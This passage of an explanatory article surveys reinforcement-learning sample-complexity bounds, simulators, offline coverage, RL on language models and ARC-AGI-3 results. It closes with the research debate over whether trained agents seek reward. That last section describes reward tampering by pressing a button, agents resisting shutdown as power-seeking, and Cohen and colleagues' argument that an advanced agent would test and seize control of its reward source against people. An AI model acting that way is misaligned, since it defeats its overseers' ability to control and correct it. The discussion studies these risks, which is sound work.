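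Calculating the effective horizon also requires the full table of the environment, which nobody has for a full-length Atari game. In seven such games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only run GORP itself, which beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. The measure also leaves out generalisation across states. An agent succeeds in BRIDGE only if it reaches the exact optimum within five million steps, so one that earns 99% of the best return counts as a failure, as does one that needs six million.

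Researchers build and choose test games partly because someone can learn to play them, so these games are not a random sample of environments either. BRIDGE shows why random exploration works well in many of them, but not how common such environments are elsewhere.

### Adding randomness

In a random environment, a fixed sequence of actions no longer works, and the agent can't average repeated tries because it may never see the same state twice. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the averages with a neural network. Their algorithm, SQIRL, follows the policy it has learned so far and then acts randomly. It trains the network on these episodes to predict the total reward that follows each state and action, applies k − 1 steps of the Bellman equation to the predictions, and picks the action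 with the highest result.

The network only has to predict well on the kind of data it was trained on, which neural networks usually do. Separating exploration from learning also avoids a problem with other algorithms, in which each change to the network changes the data it learns from next. If the total reward is at most 1, A is the number of actions, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions, the amount of data needed grows like A^k/Δ². With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, that is 400, before other factors for the length of the task and the complexity of the network. This amount doesn't depend on the number of states, but it does grow with the number of actions, so the result doesn't help with Weisz and colleagues' hard environment, which has billions of actions.

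Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to the BRIDGE environments by making each one repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

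### Later tests

Karwowski and Douglas offer an explanation for these results. An agent makes a mistake if it picks actions in proportion to how often they preceded success under its old behaviour, because it will now behave differently. The runner who avoids the ridge makes this mistake. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that deep reinforcement learning approximates this reasoning and so succeeds where the mistake does no harm. In 140 small random environments, however, the correlation between their measure of the mistake and an estimate of the effective horizon was only 0.244.

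The form of an agent's observations can matter more than the structure of the environment. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on the same environments using either images or a list of numbers that fully described the state. DQN learned small grids better from the numbers and large versions of Freeway and Breakout better from images, although the states, actions and rewards were the same for both kinds of input.

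They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the type of environment, the type of observation and three tabular measures, one of them labelled "effective horizon". A single formula for all cases explained 9% of the variation in regret, while separate formulas explained about 30% for image observations and 60% for lists of numbers. The test combined several measures and scored regret instead of success, so it doesn't isolate the effective horizon, but it supports the point that measures of this kind miss generalisation.

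Random behaviour can be a poor guide to difficulty in robotics too. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) examined two scores that rate a task by how strongly the returns of networks with random weights depend on those weights. By one score, a two-joint robot arm was easier to control than a one-joint arm. By the other, a task that rewards the arm only at the target was easier than one that rewards it for getting closer. These scores differ from the effective horizon, which uses random actions and allows for looking ahead.

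Training on many tasks can also make random exploration work well. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, proved that simple strategies such as ε-greedy (the usual name for β-greedy, with ε as the chance of a random action) can be efficient if the tasks are diverse enough and the agent shares policies between them. Suppose the combination lock comes with 20 tasks, and the n-th rewards the agent for getting past state n. An agent that has learned to get past state 10 needs only a random press or two in state 11 to learn the next task, so it never has to guess 20 buttons in a row.

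### The minimum cost of one particular environment

The effective horizon gives an upper limit on the amount of experience needed to learn in an easy environment. Each environment also has a lower limit for learners that guarantee a correct answer. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) proved such an *instance-dependent* lower bound for every tabular environment with episodes and normally distributed rewards. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) had already proved one for deterministic environments.

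For a learner that must find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ, the average number of episodes is at least log(1/δ) times

2 · min_{π′} min_ρ max_π Σ_{s,a,h} (p^π_h(s,a) − p^{π′}_h(s,a))² / ( ρ_h(s,a) · (Δ(π) − Δ(π′) + ε)² )

in the limit of small δ. Here p^π_h(s,a) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, ρ is the same probability for the learner's exploration, and Δ(π) is the shortfall of π from the optimum. The learner chooses an ε-optimal policy π′ to name and the best way to explore. It then has to rule out every rival policy π that might be better than π′ by more than ε, and the hardest one to rule out sets the cost.

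A one-step environment with two buttons illustrates this, with a reward variance of 1 and ε = 0.1. If one button's average reward is 1 higher than the other's, the expression is 8/1.1², or about 6.6. If the average rewards are equal, it is 8/0.1², or 800. A minimax bound gives the same number of episodes for both environments because they are the same size, and that number has to be large enough for the harder one.

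The easy environment still takes 6.6 × log(1/δ) tries, because noise could make the worse button look better. The number of episodes needed also depends on how often a choice comes up. If the learner must find the exact optimum (ε = 0), identifying the button that gives 1 more reward takes 8 × log(1/δ) episodes when the choice arises in every episode, and 800 × log(1/δ) when it arises in one episode out of 100.

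PPO does not guarantee a near-optimal policy, so the lower bound does not apply to it. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded when PPO's policy became optimal by checking it against the full table of each environment's transitions and rewards. PPO alone cannot determine whether its policy is optimal.

PEDEL, a 2022 algorithm, matches the lower bound up to factors of H and an extra term of order 1/ε². But it lists every policy, and the coffee robot already has 4⁴⁸ of them, or about 8 × 10²⁸, if the action may depend on the step. Al-Marjani and colleagues leave open whether a practical algorithm can match the bound.

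### Good enough instead of best

Most users would be satisfied with a policy that works. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options. One succeeds 81% of the time, 99 succeed 80% of the time, and 900 succeed 50% of the time.

To find an option that succeeds at least 70% of the time, the agent can pick one at random, try it 100 times, and keep it if it succeeds at least 65 times. Otherwise, it picks another and repeats the test. One option in ten is good, so the agent needs to test about ten options, which takes 1,000 tries, and it makes a mistake less than 5% of the time.

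To find the best option, an agent has to tell 81% from 80% for each of the 99 close rivals. With the same 5% risk of error, that takes at least about 6,800 tries per rival, or some 670,000 in all. With a million options in the same proportions, the first search would still take about 1,000 tries, while finding the best option would take about 670 million.

*Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies this problem for tasks with many steps. The learner receives a threshold μ₀, such as the known success rate of a standard medical treatment. It must name a policy whose value is at least μ₀, or report that none exists, and be right with probability at least 1−δ. An ordinary ε-optimal learner can't do this directly, because the right ε depends on the best achievable value V*, which it doesn't know.

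Their algorithm explores optimistically until it has a promising policy, then runs that policy repeatedly to check it. The exploration needs only moderate confidence, since the check catches mistakes. If a good policy exists, the part of the cost that grows with log(1/δ) is therefore of order

H² / (V* − μ₀)²,

which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Proving that a policy is the best means ruling out all the others, but proving that it is good enough means testing only that one. For a six-step task with V* = 1, the formula gives 144 for a threshold of 0.5, 3,600 for 0.9 and 360,000 for 0.99. If the threshold equals V* exactly, the expected number of episodes is infinite.

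The learner still has to find the promising policy, and Li and Cheung's upper bound on the exploration episodes contains a term proportional to S²A. With the 1.1 million states and ten actions of the earlier example, S²A is about 10¹³. In a large environment, becoming more certain about a policy therefore takes relatively few extra episodes, but their bound on the episodes needed to find it is very large.

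Another way to ask for less is to compare the agent, while it learns, with a weaker target than the true optimum. Kawaguchi's *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) uses roughly the best the agent could do after a limited number of further observations, set by a parameter h. The guarantees include a limit on the agent's error at any time during learning.

None of this helps where good policies are rare. In the tree with one rewarded sequence among 2²⁰, a deterministic policy earns either 1 or 0, so reaching a return of 0.5 requires finding the same sequence as reaching the maximum.

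## 2018 to 2026: what prior knowledge and pretraining save

The learner in that tree has to try about half of the million sequences because it starts with no information about which one gives the reward. In practice, engineers can usually start with a simulator, a record of past behaviour or a pretrained model. How much real experience these save depends on where they are wrong or incomplete.

### A simulator with one mistake

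Suppose a simulator matches the real environment in every state-action pair except one, and nobody knows which. Nan Jiang proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2018) that, in the worst case, the amount of real experience a robot trained in this simulator needs still grows with the total number of states.

In his example, a row of obstacles separates the agent from a reward on a grid. One is really a gate, and running into any of the others ends the episode. Without help, the agent has to try them one at a time. The table is calculated for 1,000 possible gate positions.

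| What the simulator shows | Wrong state-action pairs | Real episodes needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | 1 | 1,000 |
| one gate, in the wrong place | 2 | 1,000 |
| the true gate and four false ones | 4 | 5 |
| a gate in every place | 999 | 1,000 |

The first simulator is right about everything except the gate, but every policy in it earns zero reward, so the agent has no reason to try one place before another. The second shows a route to the reward, but anyone could build such a simulator by placing a gate at random, so it contains no information about where the real gate is. Once the agent has tried the false gate and corrected that entry, its simulator is the same as the first.

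The tabular lower bounds rely on the same situation. The blank environment differs from each of the hard ones in a single arm, so a learner that uses it as a simulator has a model with one mistake. In the large example, the learner still needs about 111 billion episodes to guarantee a near-optimal policy, because the simulator contains no information about where the good arm is.

Jiang's remedy is to require that the simulator be "always optimistic", meaning that whichever subset of its wrong pairs is corrected, its best return is at least as high as the best return in reality. The third simulator in the table meets this condition, because closing false gates leaves the true one open. The fourth also meets it, though it resembles R-MAX's starting model, in which every untried pair gives the maximum reward. The condition is therefore not enough by itself, and the number of wrong pairs, n,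 must also be small.

Jiang's first algorithm then works like this:

1. Compute the best policy in the simulator and run it in the real environment.
2. If it earns about as much as the simulator predicted, stop and keep it.
3. Otherwise, go on running it and record where each action leads, until some pair has enough visits.
4. Replace that pair's entry in the simulator with the recorded frequencies and start again.

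If the total reward is at most 1, this takes on the order of

n · (n + log(1/δ)) · H⁴/ε³

real episodes, up to logarithms. With four wrong pairs, six steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 36 million, for any number of states. The number of states drops out because the learner, as in Delayed Q-learning, only needs to get averages right, here those of the optimal value functions of the partly corrected simulators. Four wrong pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 of these, and the data needed grow with the logarithm of that number.

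Engineers often can't rewrite a sophisticated simulator, so Jiang's second algorithm leaves it unchanged. The algorithm ends a simulated episode, without further reward, whenever the agent uses a state-action pair that real data have shown the simulator gets wrong, so the agent plans around those pairs. The bound contains H² instead of H⁴, which gives about a million episodes in the same example, but the agent may lose good routes. If the simulator wrongly teleports the agent from the gate to the reward, the first algorithm corrects that entry and keeps the route through the gate, while the second prevents the agent from planning a route through it.

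When the optimism condition fails, the first algorithm's guarantee drops. Each partly corrected simulator has a best possible return, and the algorithm guarantees only the lowest of these. If a small reward is in the open and a large one is behind a gate that the simulator omits, the agent is guaranteed only the small one.

The learner also has to alternate between the simulator and reality. Jiang proved that if it collects all its real data without consulting the simulator, the number of real samples it needs must grow with the size of the environment, even when the condition holds. The proof uses a bandit with A arms and one simulator for each pair of arms, in which those two have higher rewards than the rest. If an algorithm could avoid this growth, running it on the same data with each simulator would identify the better arm of every pair, and so the best arm overall, from a number of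 samples proportional to log A. This contradicts the bandit lower bound, which requires a number proportional to A.

How much this helps in practice depends on what counts as a wrong pair. For the first algorithm, a pair is wrong if its transition probabilities are off by more than ε/(10H²). In a 100-step task with ε = 0.1, that threshold is one part in a million, and a simulator of a physical robot could easily exceed it at almost every pair. Jiang relaxes the definition to count only errors that change the relevant values, but concedes that a small n can be unrealistic.

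### Learning from a record

Some learners have no simulator, only a record of what an earlier policy did, and can't collect more. Whether the record is enough depends on its *coverage*, which is how much probability the earlier policy gave to the behaviour of a good one. One way to measure it is

C = max over (s,a) of d(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where μ(s,a) is the share of the data, at a given step, on that state-action pair, and d(s,a) is the share a good policy would give it. If an estimate fitted to the data has an average error e there, its average error along the good policy's path is at most C·e, because no pair counts more than C times as much on that path as in the data.

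Suppose the record comes from a coffee robot that acts at random. An optimal robot always delivers coffee in the laboratory on the sixth step. The random robot does this in one episode out of 1,024, so C is 1,024, and it takes about 102,000 episodes to record a hundred deliveries. If the recorded robot instead delivered coffee half the time, by the route that the optimal policy uses, C is at most 2. If it never picked up coffee, C is infinite, and no amount of such data shows what picking it up would do.

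The number of states affects the amount of data needed only through C. If the record is spread evenly over all state-action pairs, C can be as large as S × A, and learning then takes as much data as in the tabular case. A record of a competent policy can have a C near 1 in an environment of any size.

### Starting from a language model

A language model writes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its environment is a tree of histories, with the exponential worst case of such trees. But pretraining on human writing gives the model a starting policy that puts most of its probability on sensible continuations. (It also gives the model the concept of reward, which matters in the dispute over reward-seeking.)

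If the starting model solves a task with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With p = 10⁻⁶ that is a million attempts, whether the tree has a thousand states or 10³⁰. In the tree with two actions at each of 20 steps, a random policy needs about a million attempts, while a starting policy that takes the right action 90% of the time at each step needs about eight.

A single step where the policy almost never takes the right action can cancel this advantage, much like the one wrong entry in Jiang's simulator. If the same policy is 90% right at 19 of the steps but takes the right action at the twentieth only once in a million times, it needs about 7.4 million attempts, seven times as many as a random policy.

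The quantity 1/p is a measure of coverage. Keeping only the starting model's correct answers gives an optimal policy that produces each one with exactly 1/p times its original probability. Unlike the effective horizon, which depends on how informative random play is in an environment, this measure depends on the policy the learner starts from.

A pass/fail reward also gives the learner at most one bit per attempt, and a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success probability of p = 10⁻⁶, an attempt yields about 0.00002 bits on average, so a million attempts yield about 21 bits, roughly enough to identify one answer among a million. The learner gains no information from the transitions, because each new token is just added to the end of the text. Andrej Karpathy and Toby Ord both argued from this limit in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes inefficient use of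 a language model's attempts.

The limit matters less when the model has less left to learn. An optimal policy for 1.1 million unrelated states with ten actions contains 3.7 million bits, so learning it from pass/fail rewards alone would take at least 3.7 million attempts. A model that only has to identify which of a thousand familiar strategies works needs ten bits.

### Rewards and samples

Drawing an answer from a model takes computing time, and checking it may require a person or a slow proof checker. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count draws and checks separately and ask how far an algorithm can improve on the 1/p.

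They treat a whole response as a single action. The learner maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model, so a smaller β lets it move further. Its policies reweight the base model's probabilities according to d features φ of the response y to a prompt x:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp( (θ₁φ₁(x,y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x,y)) / β ).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of the probability that the optimal policy gives a response divided by the probability that the base model gives it.

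The XPO algorithm, which adds a bonus for exploring, needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards regardless of C, however badly the base model covers good responses. But nobody knows whether its optimisation can run in polynomial time. Online DPO, a simpler method, samples from the current model and updates it on the results. Each update is fast, but when rewards are at most 1, it can need on the order of C rewards, or e^(1/β) if that is smaller.

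Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples, unlike the number of rewards, has to grow with C. Unless an algorithm requests a reward for at least about an eighth as many responses as exist, in the worst case it must draw on the order of

min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

samples. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the last two terms are both about 72 billion, so C sets the cost whenever it is smaller than that.

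In the hard task, a single hidden response earns the high reward, and the base model almost never generates it. The algorithm can sample from any policy in the family, but only policies whose weights point almost exactly in the right direction are likely to generate that response. Searching all directions takes a number of tries exponential in d. The algorithm could instead sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C samples.

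Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards, and the number of samples it draws is within polynomial factors of this limit. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of pairs it scores stays polynomial in d, however many it draws. It then fits the weights θ to the rewards, uses θ to pick promising responses from further samples, scores those and fits θ again.

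When coverage is poor, SpannerSampling therefore needs more computing time rather than more rewards. The extra computation continues after training, because each answer from the finished policy takes on the order of C samples, or roughly a million drafts if C is a million. Foster and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that explores only with policies from the family, and returns one of them, cannot use as few rewards and still run in polynomial time.

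Learning can take much less work if the learner can restart from a partly written response and a model that writes token by token can represent the optimal policy. The work then depends on how well the base model covers single tokens rather than whole responses. If the base model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of one half, C is about a million for the whole response but only 2 for each token.

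These theorems cover policies that are linear in fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Engineers usually train many more layers.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If coverage limits learning in practice too, training with pass/fail rewards should help most on problems that the base model sometimes solves. Suppose each round of training draws eight answers per problem. If each answer is correct with probability p = 1%, about 8% of rounds include at least one correct answer. At p = 10⁻⁶, the first correct answer takes about 125,000 rounds on average, and until then every answer gets the same reward of zero.

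Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that they or others had trained this way. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries. In one training run, single-try success rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solvable in 256 tries fell.

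Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries, is about 99%. If training raises the chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

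With that many tries, a model might also reach the correct final number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the problems. They also found that the base model solved nearly all the competition problems that the trained model solved.

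By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of tries. This text improves coverage because it contains lines of reasoning that the small model would rarely or never have produced, whereas a pass/fail reward can only select from what the model already writes.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they examined keeps models within the limits of their base model, but this depends on the number of tries allowed. A thousand tries cannot reliably distinguish a problem the model solves with probability 10⁻⁵ per try from one it can never solve, and they acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries even random tokens would contain the right answer. Any claim that the base model could already solve a problem therefore needs to specify a number of tries. They leave open whether much more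 training would change the result. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given many tries.

*ProRL* (2025), on prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defend the opposite view. In theory a curriculum can avoid the 1/p requirement, as the series of 20 tasks did for the combination lock. Learning then depends on how well the model, as trained so far, covers the next step.

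### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on them, describes games played on a 64 × 64 grid, with a series of levels that combine the same mechanics in harder ways. With only two colours per cell, the grid would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ configurations, a number with 1,234 digits, which is too many to learn one by one. Yet people solved every game without any preparation.

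According to the benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calculates that an agent taking twice the baseline scores 25%. Later levels have more weight. An agent can restart a level, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that this counts as an action. Reasoning between actions does not count, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The benchmark therefore measures real experience and ignores computation, much as Jiang's analysis does.

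| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50%, as rescored |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | 99.9% |

At the launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 0.50% and sets the baseline at the upper-median player. This easier baseline may account for the higher score.

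The set-up affects the score because the model learns a game only by keeping track of what it has tried. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that July's standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model solves all six levels of a game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI ran this test itself, and may have used games other than the 55 the foundation reserves for its official runs.

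More computing also saved actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the standard set-up, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. A learner that can guess the rules needs only enough actions to tell the plausible sets of rules apart, so the number of grid configurations hardly matters.

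This works only if the learner finds the rules plausible. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software written for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar pattern on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on.

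An agent can also score high on ARC-AGI-3 while playing far from optimally. The baseline comes from people playing for the first time, so it includes their wrong turns. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 10 actions and the baseline is 40. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 100% on that level, although an agent that knew the rules could finish in 10. A level's score is capped at 115%, which an agent reaches with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so finishing in 37 actions earns the same score as finishing in 10.

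Ten actions would be too strict a standard for a learner that has to discover the rules, because even the best possible learner probably needs more. Nobody has calculated how many it needs. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but this doesn't show how close Astra came to the best possible learner. People solved every game, so the benchmark includes no environment as hard as a combination lock without clues.

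## Do the bounds settle whether trained agents pursue reward? The dispute from 2020 to 2026

We can tell from a high score that an agent does well, but not what it is trying to do. Suppose a person presses a button after each delivery, and every press gives the coffee robot a reward of 1. If the robot can reach the button, it can press it in all six steps of an episode and earn 6, whereas delivering coffee earns at most 1. The optimal policy is then to press the button at every step. Researchers call this behaviour *reward tampering* or *wireheading*.

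Since 2020, AI safety researchers have disputed whether we can infer anything about trained agents from facts like this about optimal policies. Limits on how fast agents can learn are relevant because they restrict how close to optimal training can bring an agent.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

The dispute began with a different behaviour, resisting shutdown. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, had proved theorems about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of many different goals to require the same intermediate steps. For example, an agent might be able either to switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or to stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability 3/4 the best outcome is one of those three, and the optimal policy keeps the agent running.

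In a forum exchange in 2020, Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected to studying optimal policies at all. He expected a randomly initialised network, trained on a random reward function, to get stuck in a mediocre habit before it acquired anything like a goal. He argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation. He compared optimal tabular policies to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill in very simple cases. He knew almost nothing about the optimal strategy in StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, was not going to take over the world.

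Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, though he conceded that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for real tasks. He defended optimal agents as a simplified starting point. One can also rule out some behaviour without being able to predict the rest. Turner couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let Turner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if staying switched on makes most goals easier to achieve, a capable agent should notice this even if it is far from optimal.

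Ngo answered that training determines an agent's goals, which can differ from the reward function. Perhaps training tends to produce agents that follow rules instead of planning for outcomes. If so, we could infer little about most trained agents from a theorem about most reward functions.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that his own failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and plans towards.

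Learning theory supports Ngo on one point. Turner had written that his theorems extend to ε-optimal policies, but perhaps only for an extremely small ε. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to learn such a policy grows like 1/ε². For eight states, four actions and six steps, it rises from about 600 at ε = 0.1 to 6 million at ε = 0.001. This does not affect the Kasparov argument, which only requires an agent good enough to see an obvious improvement.

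### Decision-makers that need not be optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice.

One of their examples is a deliberately stupid procedure. Its parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and it picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns the setting that leads to A into one that leads to B, and there are five such swaps. The procedure is therefore *retargetable* from A to B, and it picks B in five of the six settings. A procedure that picks A for every parameter value is not retargetable.

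In the video game Pac-Man, a player can die at once (A) or survive and reach any of a larger set of outcomes (B). Turner and Tadepalli show that a procedure retargetable from A to B leads to survival for most parameter settings, whether or not it maximises anything. They call this power-seeking because a surviving agent keeps more options open. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same work and applies it to learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game.

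A lower bound on how hard it is to find an optimal policy does not refute this result, because the result doesn't assume that the agent finds an optimal policy. But a bound can show that a learner isn't retargetable. In a 40-state combination lock, an agent that presses buttons at random has less than a 1% chance of getting past state 30 in a million episodes. It will almost certainly behave the same way whether the reward is in state 35 or state 40, as would the procedure that always picks A.

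The result also counts parameter settings without accounting for how likely each one is. Turner himself has noted that engineers are far more likely to specify some reward functions than others. And an agent that avoids dying in order to finish its task is not seeking reward in the sense that matters for tampering.

### Turner's essay of 2022

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers". He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

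His argument starts from what the reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, each action the agent takes changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π_θ(a|s),

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward that followed, and the last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward only determines how large the change is. PPO refines the same idea.

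Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Before each press, the network was processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens that processing. The robot may later discover that the button triggers these updates to its network. Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since its training never strengthened any thought about the button.

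He expected two objections. One is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. But if an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people do not pursue it.

The other objection appeals to the convergence theorems. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an algorithm such as Q-learning would eventually pass that value back, state by state, to wherever the agent is now, and the agent would set off to get the drug. Turner's answer is that the theorems require the agent to try every action, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon be dead. (The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves makes much the same point.)

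In a later discussion he added that a language model will not try every sequence of tokens even once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. He also didn't expect guarantees for finite amounts of experience to apply soon enough to matter. The agent might set its own learning rate to zero, which would violate another condition of the theorems.

One participant replied that nobody would use reinforcement learning if convergence did not roughly hold in practice, since engineers put a reward somewhere and agents go there. Turner agreed that agents reliably go there. Saying that they do so for the sake of the reward is a further claim about what they would do in other situations.

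Turner is right that the convergence theorems do not apply to such agents. But the theorems' conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the conclusion may still hold when they fail. PPO is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy for the games in the BRIDGE collection, yet it found one in 95 of the 155. An agent might likewise come to tamper without exploring widely.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

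One way this could happen is through planning. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (August 2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Every reward the coffee robot has received followed both a delivery and a press of the button, so the hypothesis that deliveries produce reward fits the record as well as the hypothesis that presses do. More of the same data cannot separate the two, but the robot can test them by pressing the button without delivering coffee.

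Suppose it gives the button hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If it spends one episode pressing the button, it expects to lose 0.99 cups' worth of reward. If the hypothesis is true, it gains 5 in that episode and in every later one. Over M episodes the expected gain is therefore

0.01 × 5M − 0.99,

which is positive as soon as M reaches 20. Over 10,000 episodes the experiment is worth about 499. A robot that cared only about the current episode would not try it, and a short planning horizon is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss.

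Their general argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends these in a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where "X-risk" means existential risk. In plainer words, they are:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
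3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. Experiments to test that hypothesis are possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen includes the last two assumptions because people would try to stop an agent that was taking over the source of its reward. He uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean able to take over the world if the agent wanted to, and his claim does not cover human-level systems. He also accepts that the third assumption can fail. A program that has only seen chessboards would probably favour the hypothesis that winning brings reward, because it is simpler than the alternative, which involves a whole world with a computer in it.

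Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. He adds up deliberately generous probabilities for everything that might prevent one, then subtracts the total from 100%. Only 10 percentage points of that total cover the possibility that every such agent run by careless developers breaks at least one assumption. These numbers are his judgements and do not follow from the argument.

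Turner's side objects that such an agent would never investigate where its reward comes from, because it isn't trying to get reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first plays of each game to find out what produces reward, and then do that. His opponents say that people manage this with ordinary expectations about what counts as success in a game. Cohen answers that when reward is the measure of success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. He adds that an agent with this strategy would have reason to consider it outside games too.

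One reply to Cohen gave the example of a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation, but doesn't take it because he also predicts that it would change what he wants. He has formed the hypothesis, as Cohen's first assumption requires, but he has not made reward his goal.

The disagreement is about whether a strategy learned in games spreads to the rest of an agent's behaviour. Doing well in new games shows that an agent can find out how something is scored, but not that it prefers the score to the game when the two conflict.

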